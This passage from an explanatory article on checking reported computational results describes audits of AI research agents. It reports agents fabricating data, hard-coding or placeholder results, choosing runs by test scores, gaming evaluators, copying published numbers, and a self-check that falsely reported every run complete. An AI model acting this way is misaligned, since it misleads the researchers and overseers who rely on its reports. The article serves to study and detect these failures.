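| 10,388 biomedical notebooks whose required software could still be installed | 12% | 8% |
| About 9,000 R scripts from the Dataverse | 26% as deposited, 44% after automatic repairs | not measured |
| *Management Science* articles under the 2019 policy | not reported separately | 68% fully or largely, or 95% where reviewers had the data and software |

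The rows aren't directly comparable. GitHub contains many homework assignments and abandoned drafts, and the first three studies ran everything automatically, while the *Management Science* reviewers could fix a broken file path and try again. Most of the failures also aren't informative about honesty; for example, a script that stops because a library is missing doesn't contradict the reported results.

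Careful checking by people takes a lot of labor. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) notes that one exercise in economics and political science needed 347 social scientists to check 110 papers. That team, led by Abel Brodeur, could fully reproduce over 85% of the results.

### Why honest results differ

Training with a new seed usually gives a somewhat different result. Recording the seed helps, but the same seed doesn't always produce the same random choices. R 3.6.0, released in 2019, changed how the `sample` function draws items, and many old scripts now pick different rows from the same data with the same seed.

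Hardware matters because computers round during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in a different order each time. Over a long training run, those tiny differences can grow until a few test items switch between correct and incorrect.

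Some scores depend directly on the machine. One problem that Meng and colleagues gave research agents was to spread a large AI model's work evenly over many processors, and the score depended partly on how fast the solution ran. The same program would score higher on a faster computer, so the researchers left this problem out when they compared reported scores with new ones.

A checker's own setup can also cause a mismatch. In the same study, a program written by The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana's early research agent, contained a loop that tuned its settings before solving the problem. A switch in the checkers' environment turned the loop off, so the program scored 22.34 instead of 26.26, although nobody had misreported anything.

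### How close is close enough?

Since honest results vary, a checker needs to decide in advance how large a difference to accept. Meng and colleagues ran the evaluator five times on each submission and set the tolerance from the spread of the five scores:

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |*s̄*|)

*s̄* is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the average is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 40, then 3 × 40 / 4,000 = 3%, and a reported score passes if it is between 3,880 and 4,120. If the standard deviation is 4, the formula gives 0.3%, so the 1% minimum applies and the range is 3,960 to 4,040.

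The rule is reasonable, but it is more lenient toward noisy experiments. An agent whose scores vary by 10% could overstate its average by almost 30% without failing. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If they show a standard deviation of 40, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 115 (a 95% interval, assuming the scores follow a bell curve), so the right tolerance could be anywhere from 1.8% to 8.6%.

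### Google's audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues made this comparison as part of the Chain-of-Evidence Integrity Audit, which they applied to five research agents, including their own, ScientistOne. All five agents used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions or sending data cheaply between clouds, for a total of 75 papers.

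The audit has four checks. Score verification runs the submitted program through the official evaluator and compares the result with the one in the paper. The check for specification violations has several AI judges read the code and vote on whether it breaks the task's rules. Reference verification looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases. The method-code alignment check has AI judges compare the method section with the code, and they are supposed to object only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

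| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

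(The scores column covers 12 papers per system because of the excluded problem.)

Re-running the experiments failed to confirm 18 of the 60 scores, for various reasons. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed helper files missing from the submission. Some of its other scores came from a modified evaluator or differed by the 2–3% that random scheduling can cause. Four of The AI Scientist-v2's seven failures were real scores from the wrong run. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the agent had presented an internal measure as the official score.

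Among all the confirmed errors, including those on the excluded problem, the team found 13 in which the paper and the code gave different values for the same measurement. Nine of those differences were under 5%, small enough to be random variation. But the paper's value was better than the new run's in all nine, and random variation should produce differences in both directions.

Confirming a paper's score is weak evidence that the rest of the paper is accurate. Reruns confirmed the scores in 11 of 12 DeepScientist papers, but the method sections matched the code in only 5 of 15. An AutoResearchClaw paper on transaction scheduling reported a score of 3,311, while the new runs averaged 3,214, a 3% gap that was just outside the tolerance. The paper credited the result to a system called STAR, which it described as having a fast approximate cost model and a compact encoding of conflicts, but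 the code contained neither the cost model nor the encoding.

The ranking calls for some caution because the people who designed the audit also built the winning system to meet the standard that the audit measures. Adapting the other systems to the five problems also took a lot of work. The AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train neural networks, so the team had to rewrite its goals and 14 parts of its prompts. Its starting code also showed how to call the official evaluator, and the agent copied that call to tune its programs, which accounts for most of its rule violations. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule violations or method-code alignment. Without it, the other systems' alignment results still range from 3 to 14 out of 15.

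People reviewed every failure that the first three checks had flagged and removed the false alarms, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks had missed. At least one missed failure is known, and the omission favors ScientistOne. On a task about arranging database tables, one of ScientistOne's programs moved values between columns to raise the score. Only one of five judges objected, so the paper counts as clean, although AI-Researcher's single violation was for the same trick.

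### Agents that re-run other people's work

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of re-running experiments, and they are now good at it when they have the original code. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper, along with questions it can answer only by running the code. In 2024 the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. Princeton HAL, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, declared it solved in December 2025. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, credits Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, after people corrected a few grading errors.

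Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the agents' logs. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing output file. On their corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. The software around the model made a large difference, with GPT-5.4 solving 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in a simpler framework. In one of those failures, a broken link had left the data folder empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition.

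The same team timed people with and without an agent. Five of the researchers attempted 20 papers in 50 sessions, and the sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true saving is probably larger, since five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the setup. The experiment measured only speed, because nobody knew the right answers apart from what the papers reported.

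Results in social science are similar. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex often gave up when R packages were missing or file paths existed only on the original authors' computers. Real archives will be harder, because the benchmark's builders had already run the code three times by hand and kept only results that came out identical. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, which uses biomedical papers as their authors left them, an agent reproduced 20 of 33.

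Ten of the SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both got all ten right when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. With a prompt that asked for results close to the published ones, accuracy was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The agents had copied numbers from the paper to fill the gaps. An agent used as a checker should therefore not see the number it is checking. It can report what the code produced, and a separate program can compare that result with the reported number.

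Agents do much worse when they have to write the experiment themselves. PaperBench, from OpenAI, asks them to rebuild recent machine-learning papers without the original code. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best agent in early 2025 scored 27%, compared with 41% for human researchers on the same papers. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page now lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5 but doesn't give the test version. The broader *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra led with 59.1% of the possible credit but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks.

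Replica, a benchmark from August 2026, consists of 310 figures from 100 papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed each figure from its paper and gave agents an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the experiment behind it, usually at a smaller scale. They also trained Faraday, an agent that directs Codex, to do these tasks. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training. An AI judge scored the attempts. It agreed only weakly with human experts, but the team had picked the tasks for that comparison because two versions of the judge disagreed on them. The experts didn't agree strongly with one another either.

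Some of the rival agents' attempts looked right only on the surface. One figure reports a test of whether an agent playing Minecraft can learn skills and use them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt wrote the skills into the program by hand, so the Minecraft agent learned nothing and the attempt did not test the figure's claim. Falck and colleagues also caution that Faraday failed on several results they have good reason to trust. An agent's failure to rebuild an experiment is therefore poor evidence against the paper.

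### Re-running a sample

A journal may not be able to afford every run, but it can re-run a random selection. Suppose that a paper reports 100 numbers, five of them are false, and the checker re-runs 20. The probability that she misses all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

because each false number in turn has to be among the 80 she left out. She finds at least one with probability 0.68. The result depends strongly on how many false numbers there are:

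| Numbers re-run | 1 false | 5 false | 20 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Re-running a sample of the results usually catches widespread fabrication but will probably miss a single false number, which may be the one in the abstract. It makes sense to re-run the headline result every time and draw the sample from the rest.

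The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false number, but a generous tolerance can let some through. If each re-run catches a false number only 80% of the time, the 68% drops to 59%. The authors also mustn't know which 20 numbers will be re-run before they submit their files, or they could take care with only those.

How the numbers are grouped also matters, because one run usually produces several. Suppose the 100 numbers come from 20 runs of five numbers each, and all five false ones come from the same run. Repeating four runs also checks 20 numbers, but the chance of picking the bad run is only 4 in 20, or 20%. With the same amount of computing, a checker who can re-run only whole experiments may therefore have a much lower chance than 68% of finding a false number.

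### Errors that come back every time

Code that makes no random choices repeats its mistakes exactly, so a checker who reruns a faulty evaluator will get the same wrong accuracy. When Brodeur's team ran the code from the economics and political science studies they examined, most of the results came out the same, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

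Re-running an analysis on a different computer sometimes exposes an error. In 2019 chemists at the University of Hawaii found that a widely used script for interpreting measurements of molecules gave different answers on different operating systems. The script relied on the computer listing its input files in a certain order, which not all systems do. Anyone who had re-run it on the original machine would have got the original answer.

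Rerunning an experiment also reproduces answers written into the code, and the exact match can make them look more trustworthy than a real experiment with some noise. DeepScientist also submitted a program that moved values between table columns. It scored 0.697, and the auditors reproduced the score when they ran it again. To expose a stored answer, the checker has to change something that should affect the result. If she shuffles the labels of R17's test items, a real evaluation should fall to roughly the accuracy of guessing, while a script that prints a constant will still report 87.2%.

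## What if the logged run never carried out the described experiment?

Suppose that R17 exists, finished normally and logged an accuracy of 0.872, but never tested a classifier. Its script contains these lines:

```
accuracy = 0.872  # placeholder until the evaluator works
mlflow.log_metric("accuracy", accuracy)
```

Nobody ever replaced the placeholder, but the 87.2% in the abstract still matches the log entry, and the binding leads to the right run. The hash chain is intact, re-execution gives 0.872 again, and even an attestation would be valid.

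A second version is harder to notice. The script can't find the dataset, so it generates artificial product reviews with labels for training and testing. It trains the three-layer network on them and classifies 218 of the 250 artificial test reviews correctly. Because the seed is fixed, a rerun gives the same 218. The log contains a believable training curve, but the result doesn't measure how well the network classifies real reviews.

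Research agents log experiments they didn't carry out when something they need is missing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* gave seven language models three tasks whose data files had column headings but no data. All seven made up data in all three tasks and differed only in whether they admitted it. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received an empty file of machine sensor readings. It reported "Data loaded, shape: (2400, 9)," gave vibration and temperature statistics for machines that weren't in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule. Anyone who found that message in a log would assume the program had read 2,400 rows. When the prompt put less pressure on the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but they made up data just as often.

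### FabScore: checking results against the code

FabScore, the system that Chen and colleagues built, looks for such cases by comparing each reported result with the paper's code as well as its logs. A coding agent does the work in four stages:

1. It extracts every numerical result in the tables and results section, along with each figure, as a separate claim.
2. It reads the paper, the code and any saved output, looking for contradictions. This settles some claims.
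3. It runs the code for claims that reading couldn't settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

The team applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers, which contained 6,978 claims:

| Verdict | What the agent found | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | the code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | the code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
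| Experiment fabrication | the code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | the code produced a different value | 3.0% |
| No code files | nothing relevant to the claim | 28.8%, with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | relevant files, but not enough to decide | |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 1,479 claims, or 21.2%. As in other studies of agents, "fabrication" describes a mismatch and doesn't imply intent. A fabrication verdict requires the agent to point to code or output that contradicts the paper, so missing code isn't enough. The first version of R17 would count as experiment fabrication and the second as data fabrication.

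Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. One of these reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal in time. Its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. Such noise makes an invented result more convincing because readers expect real experiments to vary. Another paper claimed an improvement of 15–30% on real datasets, but its scores were typed into a script with a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration.

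The rates differed enormously between sources:

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 13 of 30 |
| MLR-Agent, a 2025 research agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 15 of 30 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 16 of 27 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 22 of 27 |
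| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 3 of 30 |

The 11.7% for accepted conference papers is misleadingly low, because FabScore left more than two-thirds of their claims unsettled. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated, compared with 64% in the rejected papers. FARS did far better than the other sources, although *FARS* reports that human reviewers with access to its code and logs still found papers that didn't match their code.

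Six AI researchers checked FabScore's detections in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%). They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, so its recall is unknown. FabScore's main results come from Claude Code, but the team also ran OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its 337 detections. If the two agents divided the papers into similar claims, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications. The true rate in the 144 papers is therefore probably higher than 21.2%.

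FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in the Agents4Science papers, and the conference's AI reviewers raised no concern about 885 of them (86%). They questioned about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim, 63% relied on contradictions within the paper, and only two pointed to a mismatch between the paper and its code.

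### How many would a comparison with the logs have caught?

FabScore's breakdown gives a rough answer. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,174 were experiment fabrications, 206 were result fabrications and 99 were data fabrications. In 85.9% of the result fabrications, the reported value conflicted with a stored log or another saved file:

0.859 × 206 ≈ 177

177 / 1,479 ≈ 12%

Comparing every reported number with its log would therefore have caught roughly one in eight of the fabricated claims in this sample. About 21 more showed a conflict only when the agent re-ran the code, and including them raises the share to 13%.

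The most common cause was code that used simulated or hard-coded values (numbers typed into the program) instead of running the experiment. This accounted for about 524 claims, or 44.6% of the experiment fabrications. Another 64 claims used made-up data in place of the real data. Together these are 40% of all the fabricated claims. Many of the others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as a wrongly implemented formula, steps in a different order or a bug, which most readers wouldn't call fabrication if a person had written the code.

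The one-in-eight figure is approximate. A language model sorted the claims by cause and could give each only one label. If a claim had both a faulty experiment and a number that contradicted the log, FabScore counted it as experiment fabrication, so a log comparison might have caught more than 177 claims. The human check suggests such overlaps are common, since the researchers changed 18 of the 142 confirmed labels from result to experiment fabrication. The claims also came from only 69 papers, and one hard-coded metric can fill a whole column of a table.

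The proportion also depends on the agent. Result fabrications made up 39% of the fabricated claims from The AI Scientist, which starts from working code that people wrote, and about 6% of those from MLR-Agent, which has no such starting code.

Newer agents seem to type in results much less often. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity, but only two for presenting hard-coded results as computed ones. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent hadn't done in 68. Comparing numbers with logs could have exposed a problem in about three-quarters of the failing papers. The one-in-eight figure counts claims instead of papers, so these results don't contradict it, but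 they show that it shouldn't be applied to every agent.

In these papers, the agent had often run an experiment close to the one it described. *Beyond fabrication*, which analyzed the judge's verdicts in detail, gives the example of a paper that claimed 400 passes over the training data when the log showed 320. Another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had used nine, and a third described a term in a model that the final simulation never applied. Checks that the paper matched its code failed 52% of the time overall. They never failed for GPT-6 Astra, but they failed 56–84% of the time for six of the nine agents. (GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. A different judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.)

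### Reading the code against the method section

The most direct remedy is to look up each step of the method section in the code, as Meng and colleagues had AI judges do in their audit. A reader who searched the first version of R17 for the line that sets the accuracy would find the placeholder at once.

A program can catch some crude cases. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes AI agents for earth science that, when downloads failed, filled variables with random numbers and gave them names that made them look like a scientific model's output. The developers added a checker that examines the code before it runs and stops the agent if it finds this pattern. They also banned synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its data source must now report a failure and name what is missing. But a fixed rule catches only the patterns its developers anticipated, so an agent might get past the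 checker by loading random numbers from a file.

Smaller mismatches are much harder to find. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, mostly in AI research. In one, the paper adjusts a network's values with two computed quantities, but the code first squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1. Given the paper and the code, the best of 22 language models found 46.7% of the discrepancies. Models had particular trouble when the paper left out a step that the code performed, because nothing in the text pointed to it. Long inputs also made the task harder. *Dude* (2026) assigns one AI agent to the paper and another to the code, then has them negotiate over which differences matter. It reports finding more of the real discrepancies with fewer false alarms.

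An accuracy typed into the code should be easier to spot than a squeezed quantity, so these results may understate how well models would do on R17. But reading the code helps only if it is the code that ran, so the log needs a reliable code version or an attestation that links the result to the exact files.

An agent that checks its own work can also repeat an omission. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the script's list, and the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. A checker should work from the experiments described in the plan or the paper, not from the list of runs the agent launched.

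### Evidence from outside the script

A hash can show whether a run opened the real data file. If the publisher of a public test set posts the file's hash, a checker can compare it with the one in R17's log. The artificial reviews would have a different hash. The software that opens the file has to compute the logged hash, since a script can log the published hash as easily as it can log 0.872. This method doesn't work for a new or private dataset with no published hash, and even harmless reformatting changes the hash. A script can also open the real file and then not use its contents.

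An evaluator on a separate service, where the experimenter can't edit it, gives stronger protection if the service also keeps the labels of the 250 real test items, so that R17 has to submit predictions. Neither version of R17 could score 218 this way, because the first makes no predictions and the second has learned only from artificial reviews. But the service can't verify where predictions come from, so an agent could have an existing language model label the items and credit the score to its three-layer network. This approach also works only if there is a correct answer that someone else can hold, and a simulation of a new material may not have one.

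The time and computing power that a run used can show that it was too small for the work it supposedly did. If one pass over R17's training data takes 30 seconds, 20 passes take ten minutes, but a script that only logs a constant finishes almost immediately. For large language models, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. If the computing center's own records show a single 20-minute job on that processor, the job didn't include the training that the paper describes.

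The second version of R17 would pass this test, because training on artificial reviews takes as long as training on real ones. Someone dishonest could also write a script that does pointless calculations to use up time. The test can also miss small shortfalls. A run with 320 passes instead of 400 should take a fifth less time, but a slower machine could easily hide the difference.

In physical experiments, many instruments save a raw file with the time, the settings and a serial number, and a shared facility may also keep copies and a booking calendar. If these records show that nobody used the instrument in the week of the reported measurements, the discrepancy needs an explanation. If Bell Labs had kept its own copies of Schön's raw files, investigators could have looked for the measurements behind each graph. Such files are weaker evidence when the laboratory that owns the instrument can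 edit or delete them. Even an authentic file shows only that the instrument measured something. A researcher can produce two authentic files by measuring the same sample twice and labeling it as two different materials.

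## What if every run is real but only some are reported?

Suppose R17 did what the methods section describes. It trained the three-layer network on real product reviews and classified 218 of the 250 real test reviews correctly. But the author ran the same script 20 times with different random seeds, and R17 was the best of the 20. The runs averaged 85.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The author writes "Our classifier reaches 87.2% accuracy" in the paper and doesn't mention the other 19 runs.

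The reported 87.2% is fully traceable. Its binding leads to R17, the hash chain is intact, the code matches the method, and anyone who reruns the script with R17's seed should get 218 again. But most readers will expect 87.2% accuracy from this classifier, when a typical run scores 85.7%. The older method scored 83.2%, so if its single run was typical, the real improvement is 2.5 points instead of 4.0.

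### The best of twenty

R17 needn't have been a freak result, because 87.2% is about what the best of 20 such runs should score. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of *n* runs is below some value only when all *n* of them are. Measured in standard deviations from the average, this gives

P(best < *x*) = Φ(*x*)ⁿ

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single run falls below *x*. The expected value of the best run is then

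*E*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. For 20 runs the integral comes to 1.87, and 85.7 + 1.87 × 0.8 ≈ 87.2. (The 0.4-point steps between possible accuracies make this an approximation.)

| Runs or tests | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best accuracy | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
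| 1 | 0 | 85.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 86.6% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 87.2% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 87.7% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 88.3% | nearly 100% |

The last column covers a different kind of search. Suppose the author tries 20 changes to the classifier, none of which makes a difference, and tests each for an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that none looks significant is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. Tests on the same 250 items aren't independent, which usually lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%.

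People have always been able to do many runs and report only some of them, but it used to take patience. An agent can complete a hundred ten-minute runs on one processor in less than a day.

Reporting only the best result can be fair when the claim is about that result alone. In the cloud-network task from Google's audit, the best program moved data for a cost of 618.08, and that cost would be the same no matter how many worse programs the agent had discarded. The number of attempts matters when a paper makes a claim about the method that found the program or about performance on new data. Meng and colleagues handle this well when they report an AI reviewer's ratings of ScientistOne's papers. They give two labeled scores, an average of 4.5 out of 10 for the papers overall and an average of 6.6 for the best of three papers on each task.

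### How agents choose a run

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether research agents favor runs with good test results. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, which can each take a project from plan to manuscript without human help. They invented a task so that the agents could not rely on remembered answers. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of colored shapes. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

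Machine-learning researchers normally choose between models using separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues picked five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, with the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. An agent that ignored test results would choose the same way in both versions.

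Each agent's selection component made 200 choices per version:

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

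The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the bottom candidate in the original version, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test result. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, possibly because it scores each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once.

The reversed sets are more extreme than anything a normal project would produce, so the experiment doesn't measure how much selection inflates the numbers in finished papers. But it does show that test results influence the choice in both systems. This is a design flaw, because the selection component receives the test results along with everything else, and using a better language model would not change that.

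The same habit explains the four scores from the wrong run that Google's audit found in The AI Scientist-v2's papers. The agent searches in four stages, ending with ablations. The model that writes the paper receives summaries of all four stages and, according to Meng and colleagues, picks the most favorable score among them. For example, the auditors traced the 25.39 mentioned earlier, reported for a program that scored 22.79, to an ablation that left out a special initialization step. The program appears to have done better without that step, which would have been worth telling the reader.

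In two of the other papers the gaps were 56% and 17%. The fourth reported a score 4.7% lower than its own program achieved, which isn't what we'd expect if the agent were simply inflating its results. Some of these gaps may just come from a model mixing up which number belongs to which run.

The auditors caught these cases because the score and the submitted code came from different runs. If the agent had also submitted the code from the higher-scoring run, re-execution would have confirmed the 25.39, and nobody would have noticed that the agent had chosen which run to report.

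### Spotting selection from the paper and from the logs

Luo and colleagues also checked for choosing easy benchmarks, leakage, and reporting only flattering metrics. To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the agents, so even a perfect classifier should score only about 80% or 70%. Neither agent trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it made up, and its papers didn't always say so.

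The team then measured how well an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each fault. For each one they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor first judged them from the paper alone, and then from the paper, the logs and the code:

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
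| Selecting runs on test results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |

From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time overall, which is about as good as tossing a coin. With logs and code it was right 74% of the time. (The paper gives *p* < 10⁻⁷ for each of the four improvements. The accuracies it reports for run selection, 53.5% and 70.0%, give a *p*-value of about 0.001, which is still significant.)

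Giving the auditor the logs more than doubled the share of selection cases it caught, because the logs contain the runs that the paper leaves out. But the auditor still missed a third of the cases, and its false alarms didn't fall. Half the projects in the test had the fault. If only one paper in ten did, the auditor would correctly flag 6.7 papers in every hundred and wrongly flag 24.3, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong. The researchers planted examples of leakage and misleading metrics by hand because both were rare in the agents' own work, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

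Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. They acknowledge that their method may not catch misuse that never appears in the logs.

### Retesting a drug until it passes

Drug manufacturers face the same temptation to retest until a batch passes, which the industry calls "testing into compliance." Suppose that a tablet must contain 90–110% of the labeled dose, that a batch really contains 89%, and that the test has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each test then has a 16% chance of passing the batch. A company that tests up to ten times has an 82% chance of at least one pass, and if it gets one, the certificate will trace to a real measurement.

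The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey restricted this practice in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993). FDA inspectors had criticized Barr, a generic drug maker, for several years over how it handled failing results. The government argued that any single result outside the limits meant the batch had failed. Barr replied that one bad result might be a laboratory error and that only further testing could show whether it was.

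Judge Alfred Wolin rejected the government's rule as too strict, but he also rejected Barr's practice. If a laboratory investigation was inconclusive, Barr had two more analysts test the same sample, and it released the batch if both retests passed and the average of the three results was within limits. Results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, with an average of 90.3. Wolin held that a company must investigate before it retests, and that its written procedure must include a point at which testing stops. He suggested that passing three tests out of four, or five out of six, was not enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but that seven out of eight possibly was.

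His rules on leaving out data come closest to the problem of R17. A company that uses past batches to show that its process works may exclude a test result only if an investigation has traced it to an error by the analyst or operator. Passing a later test isn't a sufficient reason. The company must also include every batch made by that process in the chosen period, and explain and document any gap in the series. Wolin found that Barr had until recently released batches "on the basis of selective data." He ordered it to stop distributing 24 products until it had completed new studies. Pink Sheet reported that a later consent order required Barr to send its out-of-specification results to the FDA for two years after the agency approved a product's validation, unless it could clearly document a laboratory error.

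BioPharm International called the court's conclusions peculiar and argued that they and the FDA's response had turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. The FDA still applies the principle in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). Under this guidance, companies should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. They should report every result, passing or not, and keep the original data even if they have identified a laboratory error.

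The guidance also warns that averages can hide variation. Results of 89, 90 and 91 have the same average as 80, 85 and 105, but the first set suggests a slightly weak batch and the second suggests an unreliable test. In one example, a first test gives 89.5 and seven retests all give about 99. If a full investigation finds nothing else wrong, the company may release the batch despite the first result, which stays in the file.

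### Accounting for every run

A research group could keep a similar series of runs. Large computing centers use a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to processors. It numbers each job when someone submits it, before anyone knows the result, and it records the user, the times and whether the job finished. If the center publishes this list for a project, or gives it to the journal, the author has to account for every number on it. For R17, the account might look like this:

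| Jobs | Status in the scheduler's register | The author's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | finished | seeds 1 to 20 of the final classifier |
| 3 | failed within a minute | the script couldn't find the data file |
| 2 | finished | a trial with ten reviews, to check that saving worked |
| 1 | canceled after four minutes | none |

The reason the job was canceled matters. An author who watches accuracy during training can stop the runs that start badly, and the finished runs will then look better than they should.

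One job can also hide many runs if a script tries 20 seeds and logs only the best. The AI Scientist-v2's tuning loops in Google's audit did something similar. Bills for computing time can help reveal the extra runs. If R17 took ten minutes, a project that reports only that run but was billed for 200 minutes has 190 minutes to explain, enough for 19 more runs. The explanation may be innocent, since centers often charge for idle processors, and debugging can use more time than the final experiment. Comparing bills with reported runs works best for large training runs, which are too expensive to go unnoticed among the other charges.

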